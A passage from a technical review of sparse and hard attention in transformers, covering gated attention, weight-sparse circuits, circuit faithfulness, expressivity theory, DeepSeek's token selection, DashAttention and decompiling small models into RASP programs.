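The percentages are similar, but on the lower count the average GPT-2 head has one open edge for every 14 tokens, while the average Llama head has 16 for each token. The Llama model's attention is sparse, but not necessarily sharp. OLMo-7B has 1,024 heads, so even one open edge per head adds up to about a thousand per token.

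The sparse models kept most of their abilities. On standard benchmarks, the sparse OLMo-7B scored close to the original. For the Llama test, Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens. The sparse version found a hidden "needle" in 91.9 percent of tests, and the dense one in 91.8 percent. On a similar test of recalling a passkey, the scores were 92.2 and 92.5 percent. Draye and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. Both tests require finding a single item, so they don't show how well the sparse model would handle a task that needs information from hundreds of places.

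### Smaller circuits

The clearest example is the small transformer that adds two-digit numbers. It is hard to tell from its ordinary attention patterns how it adds, but when Draye and colleagues penalised open edges during training, the patterns came to resemble the method taught in school. To add 47 and 38, the position for each digit of the answer first attends to the two digits in the same column. In the next layer, the model attends to the carried 1. If there is nothing to carry, it doesn't open that edge.

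The experiments on language models used activation patching to rank components by how much each one affected the model's preference for the right answer. They then measured how many of the top-ranked components were needed to preserve 90 percent of that preference when the rest were frozen.

One task was to continue a sequence of letters that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse version needed 9. These nine looked like clean induction heads, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

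The other tasks for GPT-2 were the name task and completing a phrase such as "from the year 1363 to 13" with a later year. The tasks for OLMo-7B were longer versions of the name task and filling in an argument's name in a function's documentation. Across these tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

The number of heads is probably the better evidence. The sparse GPT-2 has about 455 times fewer open edges than the original and the sparse OLMo-7B about 227 times fewer, so their circuits would contain far fewer edges even if the computation were no more concentrated than before. In fact, the circuits shrank by a smaller factor than the models did, which means that each one uses a larger share of the available edges. Having fewer edges to read is still useful. But closing edges doesn't directly remove heads, so the smaller number of heads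 is a better sign that the computation has become more concentrated. (Some heads do end up almost entirely inactive.)

The comparison also lacks a control. The sparse GPT-2 had 1.2 million extra training steps on short sequences, and the original had none. Training a dense copy the same way would show how much of the change comes from the gates.

### Tracing features through heads

Draye and colleagues also studied attribution graphs, which explain an output in terms of features, such as one that responds to words about large size. A separate network, the cross-layer transcoder, approximates the model's MLPs using these features. The graph shows how strongly each feature affects later ones. A feature at one token can affect a feature at another only through attention, and in a dense model dozens of heads may contribute to one such connection.

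The sparse GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of a typical connection, though these averages come from only ten graphs. Calculating the contributions took several minutes per graph instead of several hours, because closed pairs could be skipped.

In one example, the task was to complete "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80 percent of the connection between the features for "large" and the answer, "small", while the dense model needed more than 40 heads. All five heads in the sparse model read from the word "large" and wrote to the last position. Their keys depended mainly on features for "large" and "opposite", and their queries on features for text in quotation marks. These features explain both what the heads move and why they attend to "large", which an attention map alone can't do.

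### How closed edges still affect the output

A closed edge can still affect the output because Draye and colleagues apply the gate after softmax, as Lei and colleagues did in SPARTAN. The token behind a closed edge passes on no value but still counts in the softmax denominator.

Suppose a GPT-2 head has one open edge with a raw score of 4 and 63 closed edges with raw scores of −4. The weight on the open edge is

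exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + 63 × exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.04

If 32 of the closed tokens disappear, the weight rises to 0.08 and the head's output doubles. The same edge is open in both cases, so a list of open edges would not show the change. A head could in principle encode the number of closed tokens in the size of its output.

The gate limits the effect of any one closed token. A token with a raw score of −4 adds about 0.6 to the denominator, while the open token in the example adds 1.6. The problem comes from the number of closed tokens, so it gets worse in longer texts. The model could avoid it by pushing the closed scores much lower. At −40, the 63 closed tokens together add only 0.4, and the open edge has a weight of 0.80.

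Neither smaller circuits nor attribution graphs can show how large this effect is in the trained models. Attribution graphs treat the attention weights as fixed when calculating how features affect one another, so a closed edge gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if its token changes the weights on the open edges. A direct test would be to alter the keys of closed tokens while keeping their gates closed, and see whether the model's predictions change.

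Applying the gate before softmax would remove closed tokens from the denominator. But the weights on the open edges would sum to one again, so a head with a single open edge would have to give it full weight. A head with no open edges would need a special rule.

### Explaining the original model

The sparse model's circuits differ from the original's in more than size. Draye and colleagues found that the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40 to 50 percent on the name and year tasks. That could be well above chance or close to it, depending on the size of the lists. Two random lists of 10 heads out of 144 would overlap by 7 percent on average, but two random lists of 60 would overlap by 42 percent.

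The open edges in each sparse head overlapped by only 5 to 10 percent with the same number of top-weighted edges in the corresponding dense head. For randomly matched heads, the overlap was 2 to 5 percent.

Draye and colleagues accept this, since they aim to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways. But someone who wants to know why the original GPT-2 gave an answer can't rely on a circuit from the sparse version. The explanation applies only if people use the sparse model itself, which has slightly higher loss.

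People also won't necessarily understand a circuit because it is smaller. Draye and colleagues counted components but didn't test whether researchers could explain the sparse model more accurately or predict its mistakes. *Self-Ablating Transformers* gives another reason not to equate sparsity with interpretability. It made small language models select a limited number of active neurons and attention units, and found that circuits were more localised even though the models were less sparse overall.

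### Making the weights sparse

The other main approach sets many of the model's learned weights to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. (This is not the Gao who ran the distractor experiments.) In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

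They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Their circuits are much more detailed than those of Draye and colleagues, with a single neuron or channel as each node and a single weight as each edge. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones.

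The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, so the final token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Removing a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance, and keeping only those nodes preserved it.

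But these models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They spent about a day of work on each of the three circuits they explained by hand.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25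 percent. The rule also had to hold reliably on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and dense models is large, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed. A passing rule shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights from the MLPs, so the percentages are not direct evidence about the weights that produce queries and keys.

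### Small circuits that give the wrong explanation

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment of Gao and colleagues with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was mixed. But some of the circuits didn't reflect what the full model was doing.

Drori tested the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

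One circuit for the real task also made a sharp head look diffuse. In the full model, the head attended strongly from the last token to the name, but in the extracted circuit it attended equally to every token. The head still worked because its remaining value channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole text carried the right information.

The search also found circuits that generalised badly. In the prompts used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could find the first person's pronoun by taking the opposite of the second person's. Many circuits did this and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81 percent of the time on those prompts, so it must have used a better method.

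The circuits found by Gao and colleagues may be more faithful than Drori's, because they set removed components to their average values, whereas Drori set them to zero. The problem still matters for anyone who compares methods by circuit size alone. A commenter on the post explained that removing many important components at once can cause it, because their effects can cancel out. The commenter suggested testing each circuit while removing subsets of the other components, chosen either at random or to make the test harder.

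Draye and colleagues rank components by their individual effects rather than searching for the best-scoring combination, which leaves less room for this kind of error. But they too judge a circuit mainly by whether it preserves the model's preference when the rest of the model is frozen, and the nonsense circuit would pass such a test. Trying their circuits on new kinds of prompt would be a useful check.

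### Pruning an image model

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether removing weights from a trained model also makes its circuits smaller. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights of an image transformer, trained it further to recover accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 object classes.

The weights did become more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into separate groups. The circuits contained about a third as many weights as in the dense model at 70 percent sparsity and a ninth as many at 90 percent, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. They contained slightly more nodes. In the dense model, an average circuit contained 15.0 percent of the nodes, and in the main pruned models it contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

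Zhang included a dense model with the same further training, the control missing from the GPT-2 comparison. This training alone increased circuit size by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70 percent added another 0.58.

Zhang also found that layer normalisation can make pruned circuits look smaller than they are. It rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so when a test removes most of the components, it amplifies the few that remain. Zhang limited this amplification, and when Drori prevented it in the story models, the circuits became much larger. The same effect could change the head and edge counts of Draye and colleagues, because GPT-2 also has layer normalisation.

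The result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who made their models sparse during training and removed a much larger share of the weights. Their models could learn a simple method from the start, while Zhang's had already learned a complicated one. Draye and colleagues also start from a trained model, but they train it further for a long time with a direct penalty on edges. They leave open whether applying the penalty from the beginning would produce simpler circuits.

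### Sparse weights and diffuse attention

These results for sparse weights bear only indirectly on sharp attention. Weights are fixed after training, but a head computes new attention edges for each text. As *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, sparse weights limit the number of interactions between a model's neurons and channels. They don't limit the number of tokens a head attends to. For example, if all of a head's query weights and biases are zero, every logit is zero and the head attends equally to every available token.

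Sparse attention doesn't make the weights sparse. In GPT-2, an open edge carries a value vector with 64 entries, which can combine many features. A circuit with five open edges may therefore still be hard to explain. Draye and colleagues needed a transcoder to work out what the edges carried in their "large" and "small" example.

One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues explained by hand depends on diffuse attention. It decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 has a query close to zero and nearly constant keys, so it attends almost evenly to the whole text. Its value channel responds only to opening brackets, so the average measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A second head, in layer 4, compares this share with an attention sink and makes the model predict two closing brackets if the share is high enough.

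Gao and colleagues used the simplified circuit, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges, to predict a mistake. In a very long nested list, opening brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average falls and the model should close the list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

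## What hard selection costs in capability

The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues explained by hand depends on a head that averages over the whole text. If that head had to attend to a single token, its output would show only whether that token was an opening bracket, and the model would need another way to estimate the share of brackets. Hard selection can therefore remove useful computations from a model, and it also makes the model harder to train.

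### Training a head to choose

Suppose a head passes on only the value of the token with the highest logit, and the top two logits are 2.0 and 1.8. Raising the second to 1.9 doesn't change the head's output, while raising it to 2.01 replaces the output entirely. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at a tie. Gradient descent can still train the value vectors, but it gets no useful signal for the queries and keys, which determine the choice. Several workarounds exist, but each has drawbacks.

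With a score-function estimate, the head samples a token according to its softmax probability, the model computes its loss, and training makes the sampled token more likely if the loss was low and less likely if it was high. This gives the right gradient on average, but single samples are very noisy. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 3.0 with the first and 2.9 with the second. The true gradient for the first token's logit is 0.025, but a single sample gives either 1.5 or −1.45. Averaging about 3,500 samples reduces the noise to the size of the true gradient. Subtracting the average loss, 2.95, from each sampled loss removes the noise in this example, but it helps less in a real model, where thousands of other random choices affect the same loss.

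The straight-through method computes the output with the hard choice but trains with the gradient of softmax. It adds no sampling noise, but the gradient is for a different function from the one the model computes, so an update can make the hard model worse. Training still requires the softmax weights of all tokens, so the hard choice saves no computation during training.

Gumbel sampling, which Draye and colleagues used for their gates, can also pick one token from many. The head adds Gumbel noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. During training, a low-temperature softmax replaces this hard choice. If the temperature is too high, the model learns from blends of tokens that it won't get once the choices are hard. If it is too low, the gradients are close to zero for most samples and very large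 at near-ties. Draye and colleagues' gates kept GPT-2's loss within about 0.02 of the original, but they don't force a head to pick exactly one token.

Gradual cooling starts with ordinary softmax and lowers the temperature during training. For two tokens whose logits differ by 1, the derivative of the top weight with respect to its own logit is 0.20 at temperature 1, 0.0005 at 0.1 and 0.00000004 at 0.05. The head soon stops learning from this pair, even if the larger weight is on the wrong token. *Learning to Focus* lets the model learn its own temperature, but keeps it between fixed limits because without them it drifted and performance dropped.

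Veličković and colleagues note that training large transformers with hard attention tends to work poorly. Training is easier with top-k attention, which keeps only the k tokens with the highest logits, because softmax still provides a gradient among them. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) compared top-k attention with full attention on eight small tasks. Models with top-k attention could learn much faster, and they did as well or better on new examples of the same kind. Restricting attention to a fixed pattern, such as a window of nearby tokens, had no such benefit.

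Ram and colleagues explain this by the range of the logits passed to softmax. Dropping the lowest logits narrows that range, which makes softmax's output more stable. Their results suggest that selection needn't slow training if it keeps enough tokens, though results on small tasks are limited evidence about language models.

### Setting the temperature to zero after training

Another option is to train with softmax and switch to hard selection afterwards. This fails whenever the right token doesn't have the highest logit. Suppose five tokens have the logits 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, and the second token is the right one. Its weight is 0.23 at temperature 1, peaks at 0.26 near temperature 0.35, then falls to 0.12 at temperature 0.1 and to 0 at temperature 0, which is hard selection. Hard selection therefore discards the part of the right token's value that softmax would have passed to later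 layers.

Veličković and colleagues link such mistakes to the size of a head's weights. They prove that the spread between a head's highest and lowest logits is at most

2 × (largest singular value of the query matrix) × (largest singular value of the key matrix) × (length of the query's input vector) × (length of the longest key's input vector)

Layer normalisation usually limits the lengths of the input vectors, so to become sharp, a head mostly has to learn larger weights in its query and key matrices. Large weights encourage overfitting, so the wrong token is more likely to get the highest logit on an unfamiliar input.

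Hard selection can hurt a model that relies on the discarded tokens, even when it picks the right one. When Zhu and colleagues kept at most about 20 tokens per attention row in a trained model, perplexity rose by 90 percent. Keeping only one would presumably raise it further.

### What hard attention can compute

Theorists study which problems a fixed model can solve for inputs of any length. In *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) compare two kinds of hard attention. In unique hard attention, a head passes on only the value of the token with the highest logit, choosing the leftmost if several tie. In averaging hard attention, it passes on the mean of the tied tokens' values.

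The difference matters for majority, the task of deciding whether at least half the tokens in a text are "a". Take the five tokens a, b, a, a, b, and give each "a" a value of 1 and each "b" a value of 0. If the head's query and key weights are all zero, the five logits tie. Averaging their values gives 3/5, and an MLP can check that this is at least 1/2. Unique hard attention returns only the first token's value, 1. It would also return 1 for a, b, b, b, b, where the answer is no.

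Five heads that each read one position could solve majority for five tokens, but a model has a fixed number of heads and the text can keep growing. Hao and colleagues prove that unique hard attention can only solve problems in AC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Majority lies outside AC0, so no fixed model with unique hard attention can solve it at every length, even if its MLPs can compute any function.

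The limit arises because each vector can draw on only a bounded number of tokens. In each layer, a position combines its own vector with one vector from each head. With H heads per layer and K layers, the final vector depends on the contents of at most (H + 1)^K tokens, however long the text is. For a model shaped like GPT-2 small, that is 13¹², or about 23 trillion. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a hard-attention model of this size would fail on texts of ordinary length.

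Averaging removes this limit. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) shows that a single head with uniform weights can compute majority, and that averaging hard attention stays within TC0, a circuit class that extends AC0 with gates that check whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. Theorists later proved the same upper bound for softmax. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), theorists had not yet clearly separated softmax from averaging hard attention in expressive power.

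These results usually assume that numerical precision increases slowly with the length of the text. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) points out that with fixed precision, softmax models are again limited to AC0. One extra "a" among n tokens changes the average by only 1/n, which eventually becomes too small to represent reliably.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained small transformers on majority with inputs of 8 to 32 tokens. The best models still solved it at every tested length up to 256 tokens, although theories that assume a single hard choice had predicted failure.

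A capable model needs heads that can select by content as well as heads that can average. Altabaa and colleagues define a family of retrieval tasks with a size parameter m. One softmax head can solve each task with a width proportional to m, but a model whose heads all attend uniformly needs a width that grows exponentially with m.

Training may not find a solution even when a transformer can represent it. Parity, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, is in TC0, but the small transformers couldn't even fit their training data. None of five pretrained language models solved majority with 128 inputs when they had to answer without reasoning first. The theory based on unique hard attention with a left-to-right mask was wrong about majority, but for 15 of 19 tasks it correctly predicted whether small transformers could learn them. Predictions based on TC0 were right for only 10, largely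 because TC0 rules out so little.

### Making softmax imitate a hard choice

In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) study when softmax attention can simulate hard attention. The main obstacle is an earlier theorem about softmax transformers with fixed weights, bounded position encodings and no layer normalisation. In these models, changing one of n tokens can change the output at any other position only by an amount proportional to 1/n, whereas in a hard-attention model it can change the output completely. One way to avoid this limit is to lower the softmax temperature as the text gets longer.

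The temperature a head needs for sharp attention depends on the gap between the highest logit and the rest. If one token's logit exceeds each of the other n − 1 logits by g, that token gets 99 percent of the weight at a temperature of g / ln(99(n − 1)).

| Gap | Temperature needed, 1,000 tokens | Temperature needed, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.061 |
| 1/n | 0.000087 | 0.0000005 |

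A log n factor like the one in scalable softmax is enough when the gap is constant. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) includes this factor in its definition of attention.

In many exact tasks, the gaps between logits shrink as the text gets longer. Suppose an induction head has to copy the word after the most recent "Mrs" in a text with several of them. All the matches would have the same logit, so softmax would average them. Yang and colleagues break such ties by adding j/(2n) to the logit of the token at position j, where n is the length of the text. The logits of any two matches then differ by at least 1/(2n), and multiplying all the logits by 6n raises this difference to at least 3. The latest match then gets about 95 percent of the weight or more, however many earlier matches there are.

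For tasks with yes-or-no intermediate results, an MLP can then round the head's output to exactly 0 or 1, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. Hard-attention models in general don't allow this rounding. Yang and colleagues prove that softmax can still approximate them at a temperature slightly lower than the smallest gap, but the constant in their bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training seems unlikely to find them, because a factor of 6n would be 600,000 in a text of 100,000 tokens.

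### Token selection in large models

Large models that select tokens to save computation avoid most of these problems by keeping many tokens at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025):

1. A small extra component, the indexer, scores every earlier token against the current one.
2. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. The layer's attention heads apply ordinary softmax to those tokens and ignore the rest.

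Selecting tokens is a hard choice with no useful gradient, so DeepSeek trains the indexer separately. In a warm-up phase, the model uses full attention and the indexer learns to predict each token's attention weight, summed over all heads. The model then trains on another 944 billion tokens with selection switched on. The indexer still learns to match the main attention weights and never gets a gradient from the model's prediction loss.

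DeepSeek found that its sparse model was not substantially worse on short or long texts than V3.1-Terminus, the full-attention model it was built from. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. But it also had extra training, which could have hidden a small loss of quality from selection.

DeepSeek's later models select compressed entries instead of single tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two types of attention layer. One merges groups of tokens into entries, then attends to a selection of those entries and a small window of recent tokens. The other compresses the text much more heavily and attends to all the resulting entries. *StreamIndex* (2026) reports that the first type merges four tokens at a time and selects 512 or 1,024 entries, depending on the model. In the smaller model, V4-Flash, 21 of the 41 layers that can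 attend to the whole text select 512 entries, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). The other 20 read a version compressed 128 to 1.

| Model | Selected for each token | Original tokens covered | Share of a 128,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 512 entries | about 2,048 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,024 entries | about 4,096 | 3.2% |

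V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation as V3.2 to produce each new token in a text of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further by training with selection from the start, without a full-attention phase. Some of its layers reuse the selection made by an earlier layer. Before its final training stages, the model performs about as well as V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters. But V4-Pro also selects tokens, and the two models had different training data, so we can't infer from this how either would compare with a full-attention version of itself.

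### DashAttention

The clearest comparison with full attention comes from Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*. Like Draye and colleagues, they object to selecting a fixed number of tokens or blocks, so their method lets the number vary:

1. Each block of 64 tokens gets a summary vector, which is a learned weighted average of its keys.
2. Each head compares its query with the summaries, and entmax with α = 1.5 turns the scores into block weights, many of them exactly zero.
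3. The head applies softmax to the individual tokens in the remaining blocks. A block's weight from step 2 raises or lowers the logits of its tokens.

The prediction loss can train the block weights directly because they affect the head's output, unlike the scores from DeepSeek's indexer. A block with zero weight still gets no direct gradient. Huang and colleagues raised α gradually from 1.25 to 1.5 during training, so selection was less strict at first. This is similar to gradually lowering a temperature, but even the final setting is far from selecting a single block.

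They adapted three full-attention models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to texts of 16,000 tokens, and gave the full-attention versions the same further training. RULER and HELMET are long-context benchmarks, and InfLLMv2 and NSA are earlier methods that select a fixed number of blocks. The table gives scores for the largest models when each sparse method discards about 75 percent of the context.

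| Method | RULER average | RULER, hardest multi-key retrieval | HELMET average | HELMET recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 85.3 | 96.0 | 47.7 | 98.3 |
| DashAttention | 83.6 | 86.0 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| InfLLMv2 | 78.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 81.4 |
| NSA | 55.0 | 12.0 | 35.8 | 35.0 |

DashAttention's average scores are close to full attention's, but it loses 10 points on recall and on the hardest retrieval task, where the model must find one item among many similar ones. The retrieval scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests only 50 questions, so the drop may come from just five answers. But the smaller models lost more on the same task, falling from 60 to 40 and from 48 to 26. A block summary probably can't preserve enough detail to distinguish one near-match from another.

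Selection helped on some other tasks. The largest model's score for learning from examples in the prompt rose from 56.0 to 62.8. But with about 90 percent of the blocks discarded, its HELMET average fell to 39.4.

Huang and colleagues also ran the trained DashAttention models with full attention. The largest then scored 86.7 on RULER, higher than the 85.3 of the model trained with full attention. Training with selection therefore did no apparent harm, and discarding blocks at test time lowered the score by about 3 points. On short general tasks, DashAttention scored 59.4 and full attention 59.5, but both models used full attention during these tests, so these scores don't measure the effect of discarding blocks.

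### What a selected set explains

In DeepSeek-V3.2, a token that a layer doesn't select adds nothing to that layer's attention output for the current token. It doesn't count in the softmax denominator either, so the exclusion is stricter than with Draye and colleagues' gates. But the excluded token can still affect the answer, because another layer may select it, or a selected token may already carry information from it.

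The selected sets are also large. The model keeps 2,048 tokens even if only one matters, and softmax can spread its weight across all of them, giving an attention entropy of up to 7.6 nats. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the model excludes nothing, so selection doesn't simplify attention on the short prompts that researchers normally use to find circuits. All the heads in a layer share one set, so the set doesn't show which head uses which token, and in V4 a selected entry doesn't identify a single token.

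Another reason for caution is that the indexer is trained to predict summed attention weights, so an attention sink would score highly even if it added almost nothing to the output.

DashAttention's sets of selected blocks are somewhat more informative because their size varies. In one test text, early layers kept more blocks than middle layers. But discarding 75 percent of a 16,000-token text still leaves about 4,000 tokens, and heads that share keys and values also share a set, which includes every block that any of them selected.

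A selected set might still be a useful first filter for long texts, since it could narrow 128,000 tokens to 2,048 before anyone studies individual heads. Researchers could test this with the removal experiments of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. The filter would be worth using if the selected tokens predicted the effects of removal better than an equally large set of recent or randomly chosen tokens.

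## Explaining heads that average

Gao and colleagues studied a bracket-counting head that attends almost evenly to the whole text, and they understood it well enough to predict one of its mistakes. An explanation of such a head has to cover what it averages and how later layers use the result, because the head doesn't pick out any one token. Several groups have tried to write such explanations as short programs.

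### Programs that select and average

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) describe transformers with a small programming language called RASP. Some of its operations work on each position separately and stand for the MLPs. A pair of operations stands for an attention head:

- Select compares every query with every key and marks each pair as true or false.
- Aggregate averages the values of the tokens that select marked as true.

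If three tokens have the values 10, 20 and 30, and the current position selects the first two, the result is their average, 15. The selection is hard, but the average can cover any number of tokens, so RASP has included diffuse attention from the start. A program can find the share of "a" in a text with the same even average that solves the majority task. It can also find the text's length, n, by averaging a sequence with a 1 at the first position and a 0 everywhere else, which gives 1/n.

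*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP marks each "x" with a 1, and a head averages the marks, so the text "xacx" gives 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. Another program sorts numbers with two heads. The first attends diffusely to all the numbers smaller than the current one, and the program counts them to find the current number's place in the sorted list. The second then attends sharply to move each number to its place.

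Researchers know exactly what a compiled model does, so they can use it to test whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. But Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not necessarily realistic. The models have no layer normalisation, and each variable has its own dimensions.

A transformer that can run a program won't necessarily learn it. Weiss and colleagues trained one to solve a counting task, and it reached 99.9 percent accuracy with attention patterns that resembled their program's. But they had trained it to match the program's attention patterns as well as to give the right answers.

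### Extracting a program from a trained model

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) goes in the opposite direction, from a trained transformer to a program. (This is not the Huang behind DashAttention.) Friedman and colleagues had made this easier in 2023 by changing the model. Their Transformer Programs have discrete attention weights and internal variables, so people can read the trained model as a program. Huang and colleagues wanted programs for ordinary transformers, so they changed RASP instead. Their version, D-RASP, keeps softmax, so it can give tokens unequal weights.

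The method has three steps:

1. Translation turns the whole model into a program. The program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. A first-layer head's logit is a sum of four terms, because the query's token or position can interact with the key's token or position. The head then averages each variable, which creates new variables for the next layer.
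2. Pruning removes as many parts of the program as possible while keeping its outputs close to the model's. Trainable gates determine which parts can go.
3. Simplification replaces learned matrices with standard ones where possible, such as "key equals query". It also replaces MLPs with standard operations, such as keeping only the largest entry of a vector.

The translation is exact if a fixed linear function can replace layer normalisation. But the resulting program is enormous, because every head makes a new copy of every earlier variable. With four heads, the two starting variables become 11 after one layer, and each further layer multiplies the number by about five.

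Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it matches the model on at least 90 percent of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program makes the same prediction as the model at every position where the model has to predict something. If the output has 50 tokens and disagreements are independent, the program has to agree with the model on about 99.8 percent of individual tokens to reach that threshold.

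Pruning can also remove every term in a head's logits, which leaves an even average. This is therefore the simplest thing a head can do in D-RASP, while a sharp head needs extra lines to specify what it matches.

The models were small transformers in the style of GPT-2, with at most four layers. Huang and colleagues trained each one on a single task with inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested whether it still worked on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. The formal languages in the table are sets of strings that follow a fixed rule, such as correctly nested brackets.

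| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These results fit a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in a restricted version of RASP.

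The failures are harder to interpret. The 90 percent test includes inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program for a model that fails on long inputs has to reproduce that model's mistakes. When Huang and colleagues compared outputs only at the training lengths, they could decompile some but not all of the models that had not generalised. A failure also doesn't prove that no short program exists. The model for brackets nested up to three deep failed because a linear function couldn't replace its layer normalisation, while models for depths of two, four and twelve gave similar programs.

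### Three programs that use diffuse attention

The first program finds the most frequent character in a string. It represents each character as a vector with a single 1 and averages the vectors, which gives each character's share of the string. For "banana", the shares are 0.5 for "a", 0.33 for "n" and 0.17 for "b". The program uses these shares directly as its output scores, so "a" scores highest. Huang and colleagues extracted this program from a one-layer model and a four-layer model. The translations had 56 and 16,201,616 lines respectively, but pruning reduced both to three.

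The second program handles brackets nested up to four deep. At each position, it must list which symbols can come next. Every string begins with a special start token, and the program has four lines:

1. Average all the tokens so far with equal weights, which gives the shares of start tokens, opening brackets and closing brackets.
2. Apply thresholds to the three shares.
3. Use the results as scores for the next symbol.
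4. Convert the scores into a yes or no for each symbol.

The start token lets the program recover the depth from the shares. Suppose the string so far is the start token followed by "(()(". The shares are 0.2 for the start token, 0.6 for opening brackets and 0.2 for closing brackets. The difference between the last two is 0.4, which is twice the start token's share, so two brackets are open. Another opening bracket is allowed as long as the difference is less than four times the start token's share. The string can end only when the difference is zero.

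This program avoids the mistake on long lists that Gao and colleagues predicted from their circuit, because the start token's share falls at the same rate as each bracket's share. The programs for depths of two and twelve are more complicated because their heads weight opening and closing brackets differently.

The third program sorts a list of integers. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the model outputs 4, 9, 10 and 15, followed by an end token. At each step, the head gives most weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so from 9 it mainly attends to 10. An MLP then keeps only the number with the largest share. At 15, no larger number is left and the remaining numbers have similar logits, so attention spreads out and no number clearly dominates. The same MLP turns this diffuse result into the end token.

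The model therefore uses the head's diffuse attention to detect when to stop. If the head had to select exactly one token, it would pass on some number even after 15, and the model would need another way to detect the end.

The method also finds sharp heads. For the task of copying a string with no repeated tokens, it automatically produced the two-step induction mechanism from the "Mrs Okafor" example.

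All of this evidence comes from small models that each do one task. Huang and colleagues think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, but they suggest that language models may contain such programs for individual tasks.

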